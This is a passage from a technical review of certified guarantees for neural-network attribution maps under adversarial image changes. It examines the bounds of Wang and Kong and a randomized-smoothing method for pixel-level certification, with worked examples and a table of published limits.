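If a region starts with a share of 0.37, like the larger blank square, and a guarantee limits the L1 distance to 0.2, the region keeps at least 0.27, or 73 per cent of its relevance. A limit of 0.74 or more would guarantee nothing for this region, because the attacker could move all of its relevance elsewhere. For a region with a share of 0.05, even the limit of 0.2 guarantees nothing.

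The guarantees of Wang and Kong limit the angle between the maps instead. If an attack empties the region completely, the new map lies entirely outside it. The cosine similarity with the original map is then at most $\sqrt{1-q}$, where $q$ is the region's fraction of the sum of squared scores. A region therefore can't go completely dark if the angle $\varphi$ between the maps always satisfies

$$\sin^2\varphi < q.$$

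Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, calculate the largest angle from the map's derivatives. $H$ is the matrix of derivatives of the map's scores with respect to the pixels, and $\xi$ is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the map changes linearly over a distance $\epsilon$, a change of that length to the image moves the map by at most $\xi\epsilon$. For a change that moves each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, they use a similar formula that adds up entries of $HH^\top$.

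The assumption can fail. In the two-pixel network with $\beta = 100$, the formula allows the gradient to move by 0.56 during the attack, but it moves by 0.65, because the gradient changes faster between the two images than at the starting point. With a ReLU, the gradient's rate of change at the starting point is zero, so the formula predicts no movement. Wang and Kong therefore used softplus units. In their experiments, up to 6.2 per cent of the attacked maps still exceeded the basic limit on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, though fewer than 0.5 per cent did on CIFAR-10. They added a correction factor that covered all of these cases, but it comes from testing one promising direction, so the corrected limit is a well-tested estimate rather than a proven one.

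Wang and Kong's 2024 paper avoids the assumption by certifying smoothed maps. If each map is an average over a ball of images around $x$, a small change to $x$ moves the ball only slightly, and most of the images in the average stay the same. From the volume that the two balls do not share, they derive a lower limit on cosine similarity:

$$T = \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + M^2 V_U^2/V_S^2}}.$$

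Here $h(x)$ is the smoothed map, $M$ is an upper limit on the size of any map before smoothing, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in only one of the two balls. Estimating the limit takes 100,000 sampled maps in the paper's standard setting. The reported time is about 15 seconds per ImageNet image.

The table applies the condition on $q$ to the published averages for integrated gradients.

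| Published limit | Size of the change to the image | Largest angle | Region can't go dark if $q$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, CIFAR-10, robust networks | Total length 0.1 | 4 to 5° | 0.4 to 0.7% |
| 2023, CIFAR-10, robust networks | 0.1 at every pixel value | 35 to 45° | 33 to 51% |
| 2024, MNIST | Total length 0.5 | 50 to 73° | 59 to 91% |
| 2024, ImageNet | Total length 0.5 to 2 | 72 to 80° | 91 to 97% |

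The 2023 limits would be useful if they held without exception. A change of 0.1 in every pixel value is about 25 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, three times what Ghorbani and colleagues allowed. But the method needs second derivatives, and Wang and Kong later called it intractable for large images on modern networks.

The ImageNet limits are of almost no use in practice, because few regions hold more than 90 per cent of the squared relevance. Their derivation is also open to question, because the formula for $T$ describes a map that changes at right angles to itself, and a change of the same length that points partly backwards would lower the similarity further. In 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share practically no volume, so the map may change by up to $2M$, which is enough to reverse it. The published figures need some further limit on the direction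 of the change to count as guarantees.

### Certifying individual pixels

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* certifies something simpler than relevance, namely whether each pixel stays among the top $K$ per cent of the map. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add normal noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15 to each.
2. Compute the map of every copy, then mark the top $K$ per cent of its pixels with 1 and the rest with 0.
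3. For each pixel, count how often it received a 1 and how often a 0.
4. Certify the more frequent value if a statistical test shows that its true probability exceeds $\tau = 0.75$. Otherwise, give no guarantee for that pixel.

The certified value is then safe against every change to the image with a total length below

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is shorter than this radius, the two clouds overlap so much that a probability above 0.75 can't drop below one half, and the majority stays the same. The argument needs no assumption about the network, and the certificates hold with 99.9 per cent confidence.

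These certificates give no relevance values, but they do limit how dark a region can become in the map of majority votes. Let $a$ be the number of pixels in region $A$ with a certified 1, $b$ the number of pixels outside it, and $z$ the number of those with a certified 0. After any change within the radius, at least $a$ pixels inside the region still have a 1, and at most $b - z$ pixels outside it do. The region's share of the marked pixels is therefore at least

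$$\frac{a}{a + b - z}.$$

For a region covering a quarter of a 224 by 224 image, $b$ is 37,632. With 8,000 certified ones inside and 20,000 certified zeros outside, the region would keep at least 31 per cent of the marked pixels. The guarantee applies to this voted map, so the user has to look at the voted map instead of the ordinary map.

Only some explanation methods give a user enough certified pixels. In the experiments, which used 100 images and five ImageNet networks, the masking method RISE had the highest certification rate for maps computed at the input pixels, followed by LRP. Gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients had rates close to zero, so the procedure gives users of these methods almost no protection.

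Maps computed at the network's last spatial layer did better, but a high rate of certified pixels can be misleading there. On ResNet-18, gradient saliency and guided backpropagation produced almost the same grid-like pattern for every image, so their pixels were easy to certify but didn't show where the object was.

Of the published guarantees, this one is the most informative about a region of an ImageNet photograph, and it works best with RISE or LRP. Its main weakness is its small radius of 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker can make a change of that total length by altering about 650 of the 150,528 values by one step each on the 0 to 255 scale. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 steps at every value, a total length of about 12, or 120 times the certified radius. Users can certify a larger radius by adding more noise, but this lowers the certification rate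 for most methods.
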